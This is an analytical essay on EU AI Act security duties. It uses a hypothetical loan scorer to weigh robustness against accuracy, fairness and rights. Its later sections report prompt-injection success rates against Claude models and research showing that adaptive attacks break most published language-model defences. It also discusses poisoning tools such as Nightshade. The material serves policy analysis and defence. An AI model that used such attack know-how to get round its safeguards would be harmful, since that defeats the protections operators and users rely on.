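An authority that enforces a security duty can test the loan scorer, find that it accepts applications built to fool it, and order a repair before the lender loses money. It doesn't have to identify a refused applicant or prove a loss, just as a fire inspector can order a landlord to unblock the exits before there is a fire.

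Comiter proposed a system of this kind in 2019, before the Commission published its draft AI Act. He called it "AI Security Compliance" and modelled it on the rules that shops must follow to protect card payments. Compliance would be compulsory for government uses of AI, for companies selling AI to the government, and for private uses where an attack would have severe consequences for society. It would be optional for everyone else, to avoid slowing innovation.

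In the programme's planning stage, an organisation assesses how attackers might strike and checks how it collects and shares data. During implementation, it changes its IT to make attacks harder. Comiter assumed that some attacks would succeed anyway, so the organisation must also have a response plan ready.

The most unusual part is the "AI suitability test", which an organisation would carry out before it builds a system. The test has five questions:

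- What value does the AI system add?
- How easily could somebody attack it?
- What damage would an attack do?
- What would it cost to do without the system?
- Are there alternatives?

These questions apply even when no person is injured. For the loan scorer, the damage would include the lender's €1 million loss as well as the refusals in attack B. The answer can also fall between yes and no. For example, the lender might let the scorer decide loans below €2,000 and have a loan officer review larger ones, which would make each fraudulent application worth less.

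To show how easy an attack can be, Comiter describes a military system that identifies enemy aircraft by radar. Even if the army guarded its training data perfectly, the enemy could collect the same radar signatures from its own aircraft. Fraudsters are in a similar position because they write their own applications and see which ones succeed.

He reaches a more favourable conclusion about a social network that uses AI to catch extremist posts. Attackers can fool the filter, but the network is then no worse off than it would be without one, and no other method can handle so many posts. This is true only if the network keeps its human moderators. If it dismisses them once the filter works, a successful attack leaves it worse off than before it had the filter. The same applies to a lender that has dismissed its loan officers.

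The test mattered to Comiter because he thought the underlying weaknesses were impossible to patch with the methods of the time. An authority that finds an ordinary software bug can order the company to fix it, but it needs another remedy for a weakness that has no fix. Comiter's remedy was to rely less on AI. He also wanted organisations to apply the test to systems already in use and, in some cases, to take the most vulnerable systems offline until they were updated.

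No legislature appears to have adopted the whole programme, but different laws contain parts of it. The AI Act requires systems to resist attack, but it selects those systems mainly by their danger to persons rather than by the consequences of an attack. The UK's voluntary code covers much of the practical content. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 of the AI Act requires a provider to ask whether a system without AI would do the job. The Act also exempts most older systems, which is nearly the opposite of what Comiter wanted.

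An opponent of a separate objective could argue that authorities don't need one to act early, since they can already enforce Article 15 without proof of harm. The opponent could add that authorities have too few engineers to look for flaws that may never matter. Gardhouse and colleagues find that effective oversight of AI agents needs deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide.

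The first part of the objection is right for high-risk systems, so a separate objective would add little to authorities' power to order repairs. It would do more to keep them informed, because a duty like the Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning would alert them, before losses grow, to some weaknesses that providers needn't report under the AI Act. These warnings would also answer part of the complaint about staff, because an authority with three engineers can't test every loan scorer on the market but can follow up a report that fraudsters are already exploiting one.

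## Could a separate security goal work against people's rights?

When an authority orders a provider to repair a weakness, the repair protects everything the system does, including its mistakes. Suppose that, without any attack, the loan scorer undervalues irregular wages, so honest applicants from one district score 55 when they deserve 65. Some of them discover that paying their rent in two halves adds seven points, which lifts them to 62, above the lender's threshold of 60. The provider treats this as manipulation and blocks it. The scorer is now more secure, but the lender refuses these applicants again.

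The fraudsters in attack A could have used the rent trick too, so the provider had a good reason to block it. But if the law required security as a separate goal, the provider would have to block the trick even if nobody ever corrected the unfair scores.

### Attacks as a form of dissent

Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that people sometimes have good reason to attack a machine-learning system. They point out that employers, landlords and the police usually decide whether to use face recognition, and the people whose faces it scans rarely have a say. Opting out can mean handing over more personal data. Clearview AI, which collected face images from the public internet, required anyone who wanted to opt out to send a picture of their government ID.

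A face recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence that stops the robber from evading recognition also stops the protester. Albert and colleagues therefore criticise DARPA, the US military's research agency, for announcing in 2019 that machine learning must be safe and impossible to deceive but not specifying whom it should be safe from.

They give three examples of attacks that could do some good:

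- Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone who suspects that a face recognition company used her photo could find out whether she has grounds to sue.
- Adversarial examples are the altered inputs of an evasion attack. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest before posting them, so that software can't automatically identify the people in them.
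- Model inversion recovers hidden features from a model. When a lender keeps its credit model secret, an attack may be one of the only ways to learn whether the model relies on race or gender.

The last example is weaker in the EU than it was in 2020, because the AI Act lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation about a high-risk system and ask for a technical test if the documents aren't enough. But refused applicants and independent researchers don't have this access.

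Albert and colleagues also describe an arms race. Protesters cover their faces, and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing and then eyeglasses that fool the software, and the state turns to recognising people by their irises or the way they walk. They admit that this may seem far-fetched, but a legal security duty would make it more likely. A vendor with no such duty can choose not to counter the eyeglasses, but the AI Act ties its requirements to the state of the art, so a vendor it covers may have to adopt each new defence once it becomes standard.

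The argument's weak point is that protesters aren't the only people who can exploit a flaw. A badly secured face recognition system may let a stalker steal the database, or let someone plant a false match that gets an innocent person arrested. The eyeglasses will also be easier to get for people with technical friends. Leaving a harmful system insecure is a poor substitute for banning it, although insecurity may be the only protection people have where a ban is unlikely.

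In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) examined whether researchers take such uses seriously. They read 91 papers on attacks and defences from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference that required authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Of the 88 papers with such a statement, 62 treated robustness as a final value, meaning good whatever the system does, and only 11 clearly did not. In 38 statements the researchers assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, and in eight they rejected that view.

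A "final value" is close to a separate objective, so these results should worry a legislator who expects the same researchers to help write technical standards. But they are weak evidence of the researchers' considered opinions, because 58 of the 88 statements mainly restated their papers' conclusions. An author who writes that robust models will make self-driving cars safer may never have thought about surveillance.

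### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

Whether a protester, an artist or a researcher counts as an attacker under Article 15(5) depends on the meaning of "unauthorised third parties" and on whether that person exploits a vulnerability. Recital 76 uses "malicious" instead, while recital 77 uses "unauthorised". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for hiring software, quotes the two recitals together. A protester may be unauthorised without being malicious. However, the article's wording outweighs the recital's, and no provider could build a defence that detects motives.

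Gardhouse and colleagues describe the duty more broadly, as resistance to "users or third parties" who deliberately try to bypass a system's safeguards. On that reading, people entitled to use a system can also count as attackers.

A protester in an ordinary mask probably isn't exploiting a vulnerability, since she only hides her face. Glasses patterned to make the model identify her as someone else are different, because Article 15(5) lists inputs designed to cause a mistake. She could argue that nobody needs authorisation to wear glasses, but a court that accepted this would have trouble rejecting the fraudsters in attack A if they argued that anyone may apply for a loan. So systems probably have to resist both the glasses and the fraud. This duty binds only providers, and the AI Act doesn't forbid anyone to wear the glasses, though some countries restrict face coverings at demonstrations.

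Artists are in a stronger position. Many use Glaze, a free tool that makes small changes to a picture so that AI models misread the artist's style. Nesta, a British innovation charity, gives the example of a realist charcoal drawing that a model takes for modern abstract art, and reports over a million downloads. Nightshade, a related tool, alters pictures so that they damage models trained on them. These tools appeal to artists partly because OpenAI's opt-out form removes their images only from future datasets (Yacura, 2024, *Self Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*). The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Artists Are Using Poisoned Pixel Cloaks to Protect Their Art From AI* quotes a complaint that developers have ignored opt-out lists without consequences.

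Nightshade is technically data poisoning, which Article 15(5) lists. *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024) distinguishes poisoning, which aims to make a model fail, from a related technique that aims to keep a model from using someone's data. In that technique, people add invisible noise to their data so that a model can't learn anything useful from it. Glaze fits this protective aim better than Nightshade does. But even with Nightshade, the artist altered her own picture on her own website, and the developer put it into the training set. Most image generators also aren't high-risk systems, so Article 15 rarely applies to them.

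The kind of defence that developers choose matters more to artists. A filter that detects altered pictures and drops them from the training data gives the artist what she wanted. A tool that strips out the alteration lets developers train on her picture against her wishes. Both defences make the model more resistant to poisoning, and a technical standard could require the filter.

The text is least helpful to researchers who look for bias. Recital 76 names membership inference as a cyberattack, but Albert and colleagues recommend it as one way to hold companies to account. A researcher could instead test the loan scorer from outside by comparing applicants from one district with similar applicants from elsewhere. If the lender approves 55% of the first group and 60% of the second, she needs about 1,530 applications from each group, or 3,060 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting that gap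 at the usual 5% significance level. If the lender allows each person two applications a month, she needs 128 volunteers for a year.

She doesn't alter the scorer or exploit a flaw, so the main rule in Article 15(5) doesn't cover her. But the limit on applications that makes it harder for fraudsters to rehearse attack A also makes her study slow and expensive. If she uses invented identities to get around the limit, the lender will see her as another fraudster.

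### Logs, identity checks and secrecy

Many security measures work by collecting information about people. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must automatically record events, and deployers generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. Logs could help the provider work out how the false repayment records in attack B got in. But they also record honest people's dealings with the system, and an intruder can steal that information.

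Identity checks raise a similar problem. To stop attack A, the lender could require a live video and data about the applicant's phone. If 200 of its 10,000 applications a year are fraudulent, 9,800 honest applicants have to hand over more data so that the lender can catch the 200 fraudulent ones. That may be reasonable for a large loan, but it's harder to defend for a loan of €300.

Existing law limits this collection to some extent. The GDPR accepts network security as a reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to process no more data than they need and to let the user opt out of security logging. But the loan scorer's user is the lender, so the Act gives applicants no opt-out.

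Logging can also protect people, depending on who reads the logs. In 2020 Albert and colleagues themselves recommended that vendors build in features to record and report how clients use a system and what attacks it faces. Police could use such logs to identify protesters if no one else had access to them, but an independent inspector who could read them might discover that the police had been scanning a protest.

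Secrecy about defences is easier to justify in AI than in ordinary software, because attackers who know how a defence works can design around it. The provider must tell the lender what level of cybersecurity to expect, as Kamara and Bassini point out, but it doesn't have to tell applicants. Suppose the lender adds a filter that flags batches of similar applications. It catches some fraudsters, but also people who filled in their forms with help from the same debt charity. Outsiders can't find that out while the filter is secret. The AI Act also puts police and migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

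### Security as a justification for state power

Some political scientists use the term "securitisation" for what happens when a government persuades the public that something threatens its survival, and can then justify measures that ordinary politics wouldn't allow. The worry for AI is that officials could cite a separate security goal to defend surveillance, secrecy or a ban on tools like Glaze.

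The French case on storing everyone's connection data gives this worry some basis in Europe. The Court of Justice distinguished personal security from public security in that case, but a law that made "security" a goal without defining it would blur the distinction. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its safeguards don't apply where governments make their strongest security claims.

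This critique is much weaker against a narrow duty. Requiring providers to make a loan-scoring system resistant to manipulation does not let officials search phones or store messages. Careful drafting can also limit official powers. Under the NIS 2 Directive, national response teams can scan an organisation's network for serious vulnerabilities if the organisation asks, but otherwise they can only run non-intrusive scans of publicly accessible systems. The critique is therefore mainly a reason to define the goal as making particular systems resistant to manipulation, and to keep national security out of the definition.

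### Which safeguards already exist

A separate security goal doesn't have to override other goals. Most of the objections also apply to Article 15 as it stands, because it already requires systems to resist both fraudsters and protesters. But today a provider that finds the rent trick can argue that closing it harms the people the Act protects. A separate goal would take away that argument unless the legislator states that rights limit the security duty.

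The Charter already does this in general terms, since any limit on a right must have a basis in law and be proportionate. Recital 77, in the European Commission's copy, also brings fundamental rights into the security assessment of a provider that relies on the Cyber Resilience Act. For the rent trick, that would mean correcting the scores for irregular wages when it closes the trick. But recitals don't bind, and a provider that judges its own compliance has little reason to favour people who aren't its customers. (Who should weigh security against accuracy, fairness and privacy is a separate problem.)

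Another reply is to check that a use is lawful before asking whether it is secure. The AI Act bans untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases and tightly restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Public bodies, and lenders that use credit-scoring systems, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it.

Legality is a weaker safeguard outside the EU, because a government that suppresses protest can make its own surveillance lawful. Albert and colleagues propose that vendors refuse clients with poor human rights records and refuse to harden systems against protesters. They concede that such voluntary measures have struggled to curb the spyware trade. The EU's export rules go further by requiring a licence for surveillance technology if the authorities tell the exporter that the buyer may use it for internal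 repression. Within the EU, a vendor that sold police a system without defences against protesters would probably breach Article 15, so it could follow the proposal only by refusing the sale.

The objection about protesters therefore partly holds. Legislators could weaken it by requiring face recognition systems to resist break-ins and poisoning, which endanger the people in the database, but not to defeat every disguise. Police searching for a kidnapper would object to this exception for disguises. It would also have to apply only to systems that identify people in public, because a general exception for evasion would excuse the weakness behind attack A.

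The law protects researchers best when they find ordinary security flaws. Under the NIS 2 Directive, each EU country must appoint a response team to mediate between the finder of a flaw and the manufacturer, and the finder can stay anonymous. A recital in the directive encourages countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting these researchers. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a disclosure policy.

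None of these rules clearly helps the researcher who tests the loan scorer for bias. NIS 2 defines a vulnerability as a flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a scorer that marks down applicants from one district may have no such flaw. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data, but only from very large online platforms and search engines.

Better security could put a researcher who tests a lender for discrimination at greater risk under criminal law. A 2013 EU directive requires countries to punish people who enter a computer system without permission by getting past a security measure. A researcher who uses the lender's normal application form is fairly safe. But each new identity check or limit on applications is another measure she might have to get past, so a stronger security duty could make more research criminal even if no legislator intended that.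 A separate objective would aggravate this objection more than any other, but it is also easy to answer. The legislator could extend the protection for good-faith security research to tests for discrimination, and require lenders to give approved researchers a way to send more than two applications a month.

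## Who decides when security costs accuracy, fairness or privacy?

Blocking the rent trick changes the scores of people who split their rent, but some defences change how a model judges everybody. The most common is adversarial training. For each past loan in the training data, the developer looks for the small alteration that would mislead the model most, such as overstating income by 5%, and trains the model to judge the altered record correctly too. Researchers call the largest alteration they allow the attack budget. A model trained this way is harder to fool, but it often makes more mistakes on honest applications. Under the AI Act, the provider has most of the say in whether the added security justifies those mistakes.

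### How much accuracy a defence costs

Around 2019, several researchers argued that the conflict between accuracy and robustness to attack was inherent in the problem. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task that no linear model (one that adds up its weighted inputs) could do well both normally and under attack, as Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) recount in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*.

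A model's accuracy can come from many weak signals, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a small change to each of them can wipe out their combined effect. Suppose the loan scorer looks at 25 spending habits, and each one independently points the right way for 60% of applicants. The majority of the 25 is then right about 85% of the time. If a fraudster can nudge every habit until it points the wrong way 60% of the time, that falls to about 15%. A model that looks only at missed payments, which the fraudster can't alter, might be right 80% of the time with or without an attack. It is much safer, but five points less accurate when there is no attack.

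Nakkiran suspected that the problem was overly simple models, and Morris and colleagues have now proved a related result. They compare a robust model's boundary between two classes, here good and bad borrowers, with the best possible model's boundary. If the robust model is flexible enough, the gap between the boundaries is at most a constant times the attack budget, or a constant times the budget's square root if the ideal boundary has corners.

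A small shift in the line can still change many decisions if many applicants are close to it. The finite-data version of the proof also requires roughly 10²⁰ loans, assuming ten inputs, a budget of 0.1 and a middling value for one of the constants. So the conflict may be avoidable in principle, but a lender with a few hundred thousand past loans can't count on avoiding it.

In image experiments, the conflict between accuracy and security has shrunk but persists. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, compared 12 training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. The method with the highest ordinary accuracy, MMA, classified 85.5% of normal photos correctly but only 37.2% under attack. Their own method scored 82.8% and 51.7%. It beat ReBAT, a strong method from 2023, on both measures (82.1% and 50.7%), so some of ReBAT's loss of accuracy was unnecessary. They attribute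 part of this loss to photos that are already borderline for the model. Training with weaker alterations of those photos raised ordinary accuracy and left resistance to attack almost unchanged. But models with no defence reach roughly 95% on normal photos, so even the most accurate of the 12 methods loses about 10 percentage points.

Developers can also give up too much accuracy for little added security. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training ReBAT against a stronger attacker lowered its ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised its accuracy under attack by only a fifth of a percentage point.

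According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), developers have improved the trade-off by adding unlabelled examples, which have no known right answer. A lender has plenty of these, since it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Evidence from loan data

Results on photos are a poor guide to loan applications, because the entries in an application have to be consistent with one another. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) attacked models trained on about 1.2 million credit requests, using only applications that met this condition. Adversarial training raised one type of model's accuracy under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%, and its ordinary accuracy from 69.5% to 73.9%. With another type, ordinary accuracy fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, and accuracy under attack fell too.

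The first result, an apparent gain with no trade-off, is hard to interpret because a third type of model scored 0.0% after adversarial training, with and without an attack. Even a model that gave every applicant the same answer would be right about some of them, so the figures probably count only one kind of case, most likely the loans that the lender should refuse. If so, the gain from 69.5% to 73.9% means that the model caught more bad loans, but it may also have refused more good borrowers.

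Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, used data from the same American lending platform, Lending Club, and let the attacker alter only what an applicant controls. They report that training three types of model on a mixture of attacks preserved ordinary performance and gave the most balanced resistance. Training against a single attack protected the model well from that attack and similar ones, but poorly from random corruption of the entries.

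Niewzwaag and colleagues provide the best evidence that a loan-scoring model can resist attack without becoming less accurate. But their evidence comes from one platform, and they didn't test decision trees, which lenders often use. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) still describes lower accuracy and longer training as typical of robust models.

### Unequal effects and leaks

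Even when the average loss is small, it can fall mostly on a few groups. Xu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a model adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93% of normal car photos but only 65% of normal cat photos. Under attack, the figures were 67% and 17%. The training set had equal numbers of each, and undefended models didn't show the same disparity. The same could happen to groups of people, such as a district whose honest applicants mostly score near 60, because moving the cutoff first affects those closest to it.

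Leaving a model undefended can also be unfair. If fraudsters fool the scorer, the lender may raise its rates or tighten its threshold, which hurts honest borrowers. But in the rent trick example, the applicants who exploited the flaw were the ones the model had scored unfairly. Whether a defence makes a scorer fairer therefore depends on the case, and the provider has to measure the effect on each group.

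On privacy, Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarial training could make an image model up to 4.5 times more vulnerable to membership inference. This is probably because a model trained to give the same answer for every slight variation of a record depends more heavily on that record. An attacker who used membership inference on the loan scorer might learn that a certain person once borrowed from the lender.

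A provider that defends against evasion may weaken its defence against membership inference. Making security a separate objective wouldn't help here, because both defences are part of security.

### Three versions of the loan scorer

Suppose the provider trains three models on the same data and tests each against the same attack, in which a fraudster can change the entries he controls by up to 5%. Model 1 gets 90% of normal applications right and 40% of attacked ones. Model 2 gets 87% and 70%. Model 3 gets 86% and 65%, which is worse than Model 2 on both measures, so neither measure gives a reason to choose it over Model 2.

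The choice between models 1 and 2 depends on what share of applications are attacks. If that share is *q*, model 1's average accuracy is 90 − 50*q* and model 2's is 87 − 17*q*. The two are equal when 33*q* = 3, or *q* is about 9%.

| Share of applications that are attacks | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 86.0% |
| 2% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 85.6% |
| 9.1% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.1% |
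| 20% | 80.0% | 83.6% | 81.8% |

In attack A, 200 of 10,000 applications (2%) were fraudulent, so model 1 is better on average accuracy. It makes 234 fewer mistakes a year.

The lender would calculate differently. Model 1 lets through 120 of the 200 fraudsters and model 2 lets through 60, so model 2 prevents 60 fraudulent loans of €5,000, saving €300,000. Model 2 also makes 294 more mistakes on the 9,800 honest applications. If all of these are wrongly refused good borrowers, and the lender earns €400 on a good loan, the mistakes cost €117,600. On these assumptions, the lender should prefer model 2 whenever at least 0.8% of applications are attacks, and here 2% are.

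A provider that follows Article 9 and counts only harm to persons should choose model 1, because the fraudsters' success hurts no applicant, while each of the 294 refusals hurts a person. In this example, a duty to resist attack A protects the lender's money but harms honest borrowers. A separate objective is much harder to justify here than when the defence only takes the provider engineering time.

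Suppose the law sets a floor requiring a scorer to get at least 60% of attacked applications right. The provider then cannot sell model 1, however rare attacks are, and sells model 2 instead. The floor causes 234 extra mistakes per 10,000 applications at a 2% attack rate but prevents 360 at a 20% rate. A floor of 75% would rule out all three models, and the provider would have to build a better one or stop selling. A law concerned only with protecting people could set such a floor for attacks that hurt applicants, but it would have trouble justifying one for attack A.

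One argument for the floor is that the share of attacks depends on the model. The 9% figure assumes that fraudsters try equally often whichever model the lender uses. But an attempt succeeds 60% of the time against model 1 and 30% of the time against model 2, so fraudsters would presumably prefer the lender with model 1, and its share of attacks might rise above 2%.

### Carovano and Meinke's proposal

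Model 3 is the easy case. *Improving Fairness and Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Carovano and Meinke, 2023) proposes banning its sale. The paper was presented at a workshop on algorithmic fairness while the AI Act was still a draft. To illustrate the proposal, Carovano and Meinke trained models to predict job applicants' success from photos of their faces. They chose this use because the draft treated it as high-risk and other researchers had already questioned its fairness and robustness.

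They plotted each model's error against its unfairness, and then against its vulnerability to altered inputs. On each plot, some models can be beaten on one measure only by models that do worse on the other. These models form a curve called the Pareto frontier. For the loan scorer, models 1 and 2 are on it and model 3 isn't. Carovano and Meinke want the law to require providers to sell only models on the frontier, once it has settled which groups to protect, what counts as fair and which attacks matter.

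The duty doesn't determine which model on the frontier a developer should sell, so the proposal adds a public body, the "AI Institute". Standards bodies would continue their work under its supervision, but it could overrule them and set binding definitions, benchmarks and thresholds for particular uses. The European Parliament would approve each binding threshold. The proposal doesn't require a separate institution and would give the job to the "AI Office" that amendments to the draft had just proposed (the Commission's own AI Office came later). Where there is no threshold, a "reasonability principle" would require developers to avoid extremes, such as a very accurate model that is easy to attack, and to explain in the technical documentation why they rejected the other models on the frontier.

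They worry, rightly, that developers will otherwise defend against whichever threats interfere least with profit. The ban on dominated models is attractive because it requires no one to sacrifice anything, but it's easy to get around. If a provider trains only one model, there is nothing to compare it with, so it is automatically on the frontier. Comparing it with other providers' models would close that loophole, but competitors rarely publish theirs, and the frontier moves. ReBAT beat most of its rivals in 2023 but was behind on both measures by 2026. A provider whose loan scorer fell behind in the same way might have to withdraw it, even though it was no worse than on the day it passed.

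Adding measures also weakens the duty. Suppose model 3 treats the city's districts almost equally, and model 2 is 6 points less accurate in one district than elsewhere. If fairness counts, model 3 is back on the frontier and the law forbids none of the three. Adding privacy as a fourth measure would make it even rarer for one model to be clearly worse than another.

Someone might reasonably object to scoring people's faces at all, as the photo experiment does. The frontier ranks the available models but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough to use.

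Carovano and Meinke acknowledge that the duty doesn't work for general-purpose models. A model that can do almost anything has too many possible measures of fairness and security for anyone to plot the frontier. They would wait until someone builds the model into a particular high-risk system and test it there. If the lender added a language model to read employers' letters, for example, the provider could measure how often the model follows an instruction planted in a letter. This is sensible, but by then the provider is choosing among a few finished models from other companies and can't do much about how they were trained.

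### Who should set the balance

The adopted Act leaves most of the choice to the provider. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider how the requirements interact and to achieve "an appropriate balance" in meeting them, and Annex IV requires it to document any trade-offs. The Act does not quantify that balance, so unless a standard does, the provider has to decide and justify its decision.

An authority could probably object to model 3, because a provider that already has model 2 can hardly call a worse model appropriate. It would struggle to object to model 1 or model 2. The provider can write that model 1 spares 294 honest applicants, or that model 2 stops €300,000 of fraud, and either explanation would seem reasonable. Since the provider of a credit scorer assesses its own compliance, the first outsider to read that explanation may be an official investigating a complaint.

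There is a decent case for letting the provider decide. It knows the data and the attacks better than regulators in Brussels do, and a lender of €300 loans may need a different balance from a mortgage bank. But the provider also has a reason to favour accuracy over security, because buyers will compare its declared accuracy of 90% with a competitor's 87%. The Act requires it to declare accuracy, whereas a lender that wants to know how the credit scorer performs under a particular attack may have to ask.

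Standards bodies could set a common test and a floor. Carovano and Meinke object that these bodies lack democratic representation and are open to capture by industry, and that it is unclear how far courts can review their work. This objection is weak for the design of the test, which involves technical choices, such as attack budgets, on which few members of parliament have views. It's much stronger for the floor, which in the example decides whether honest applicants or the lender loses out. Because harmonised standards are voluntary, a provider that disliked the floor could also try to avoid it.

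Lawmakers have the legitimacy to make these trade-offs, but they are slow. Carovano and Meinke expect parliamentary approval to add little bureaucracy, which seems optimistic. Setting one fairness threshold and one security threshold for each of Annex III's eight areas would already take 16 votes, before any updates, and several areas cover quite different uses. A single security threshold might also lead providers to train their systems against only the attack being tested, and Niewzwaag and colleagues found that such defences protect poorly against other kinds of manipulation. The law would therefore need minimum thresholds for several attacks at once.

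The Commission can already act faster by adopting common specifications when suitable standards are missing. Providers must follow them or justify an equivalent solution. This would let a public body set minimum requirements without creating a new institute, but Parliament would not vote on them.

It would make more sense for elected politicians to limit how many honest people a system may refuse for each fraud it blocks. Switching from model 1 to model 2 blocks 60 frauds and refuses 294 honest people, or about five refusals for each fraud. Whether five is too many isn't a technical question. Because the limit wouldn't mention attacks, it wouldn't go out of date when somebody invents a new one. Engineers and standards bodies could then work out which defences stay within the limit.

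## Can resistance to manipulation be measured well enough for a legal threshold?

A limit on how many honest people a scorer may refuse for each fraud it blocks works only if someone can estimate how many frauds it blocks. Both this limit and a requirement that the scorer get at least 60% of attacked applications right need a measurement that the provider and an authority would roughly agree on if they tested the same system. Engineers can measure resistance to a particular attack, but the result depends heavily on how they set up the test.

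### Testing the loan scorer

The provider starts with a threat model. Suppose the fraudsters know which entries the scorer uses but not how heavily it weights them. They can alter the entries they control by up to 5%, and they want loans they won't repay. The lender accepts two applications a month from each person, so 50 accomplices get 100 tries a month.

Next, the provider chooses the attacks, such as the rent trick and several ways of overstating income. It alters and resubmits 300 applications that the scorer rightly refused. An attempt succeeds if the altered application scores above 60.

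This count of successful manipulations doesn't depend on who loses money or a loan, so it suits a separate security objective. Under a law concerned only with persons' rights, the provider would also have to estimate how many people each successful manipulation would harm.

If six of the 300 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 2%. A second test with another 300 applications might produce four successes or nine, so the provider should also report a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true rate in 95% of such tests. Here the interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the legal limit were 3%, the provider couldn't say with much confidence whether the scorer met it.

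A test in which no attack succeeds also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If that rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Zero successes in 300 attempts therefore rules out rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but it can't rule out 0.5%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

If each try has a 1% chance of success and the fraudsters have 100 tries a month, their chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the lender notices the pattern and blocks them after ten tries, the chance falls to about 10%. Without that block, the provider would have to cut the success rate to 0.1% to get the same result. A legal limit based only on how often tries succeed against the model would not count the protection the lender adds by detecting and blocking fraudsters.

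Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next. They also apply only to the kinds of attack tested. If the provider tried 300 ways of overstating income, the 1% bound covers only that kind of attack, and the scorer might still approve every applicant who splits the rent. More attempts to overstate income would narrow the interval but wouldn't test for this weakness.

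### What happens when attackers try again

Most of the recent figures come from tests of prompt injection against language models, but testing the scorer for fraud raises the same statistical problems.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat cites Anthropic's system card, the safety document published with the model. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% at 15.

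The table compares these results with what independent attempts would have produced.

| Model | Rate at one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

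The observed rates are lower, probably because some targets are much harder than others. If each attempt succeeds 9.4% of the time in half of the test scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate for one attempt is 4.7%, but even after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only about half the scenarios. A regulator therefore can't calculate the success rate after 100 attempts from a test that allows only one. The test has to allow as many attempts as a real attacker would get.

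A test in which no attack succeeds can also look better than it is if the attempts are not independent. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that a large set of attacks found by a red team (testers who play the attacker) may be one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left some agents easier to hijack. If the provider's 300 attempts on the scorer are ten ideas with 30 small variations each, zero successes are closer to zero out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

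A reported attack success rate of zero calls for the same caution. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of the situations the agent will meet, up to 2.3% of such situations could still be vulnerable.

VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 manipulation attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly in a graphical one. A threshold for the model alone would have to ignore one of those results. It makes more sense to test the model inside the finished system, which is what Article 15 covers.

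### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The paper objected that developers usually tested such defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or against automated attacks with little computing power.

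Nasr and colleagues chose the attack most likely to work against each defence and adapted it to that defence. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most defences. Two of the defences, which make the model's real task more explicit, had let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard test set, but both let through more than 95% of the adapted attacks. In an online contest the team ran, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other.

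*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Google's developers, reaches a similar view. It notes that earlier defences had been tested only against fixed sets of handwritten attacks, and that a model trained on known attacks may still fail against new ones in the same scenario.

The best objection to these results is that the attackers were unrealistically strong. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of processors offers no real security. That is a sensible rule for a widely used chatbot, but loan fraudsters who submit two applications a month can't run millions of trials unless they have their own copy of the model.

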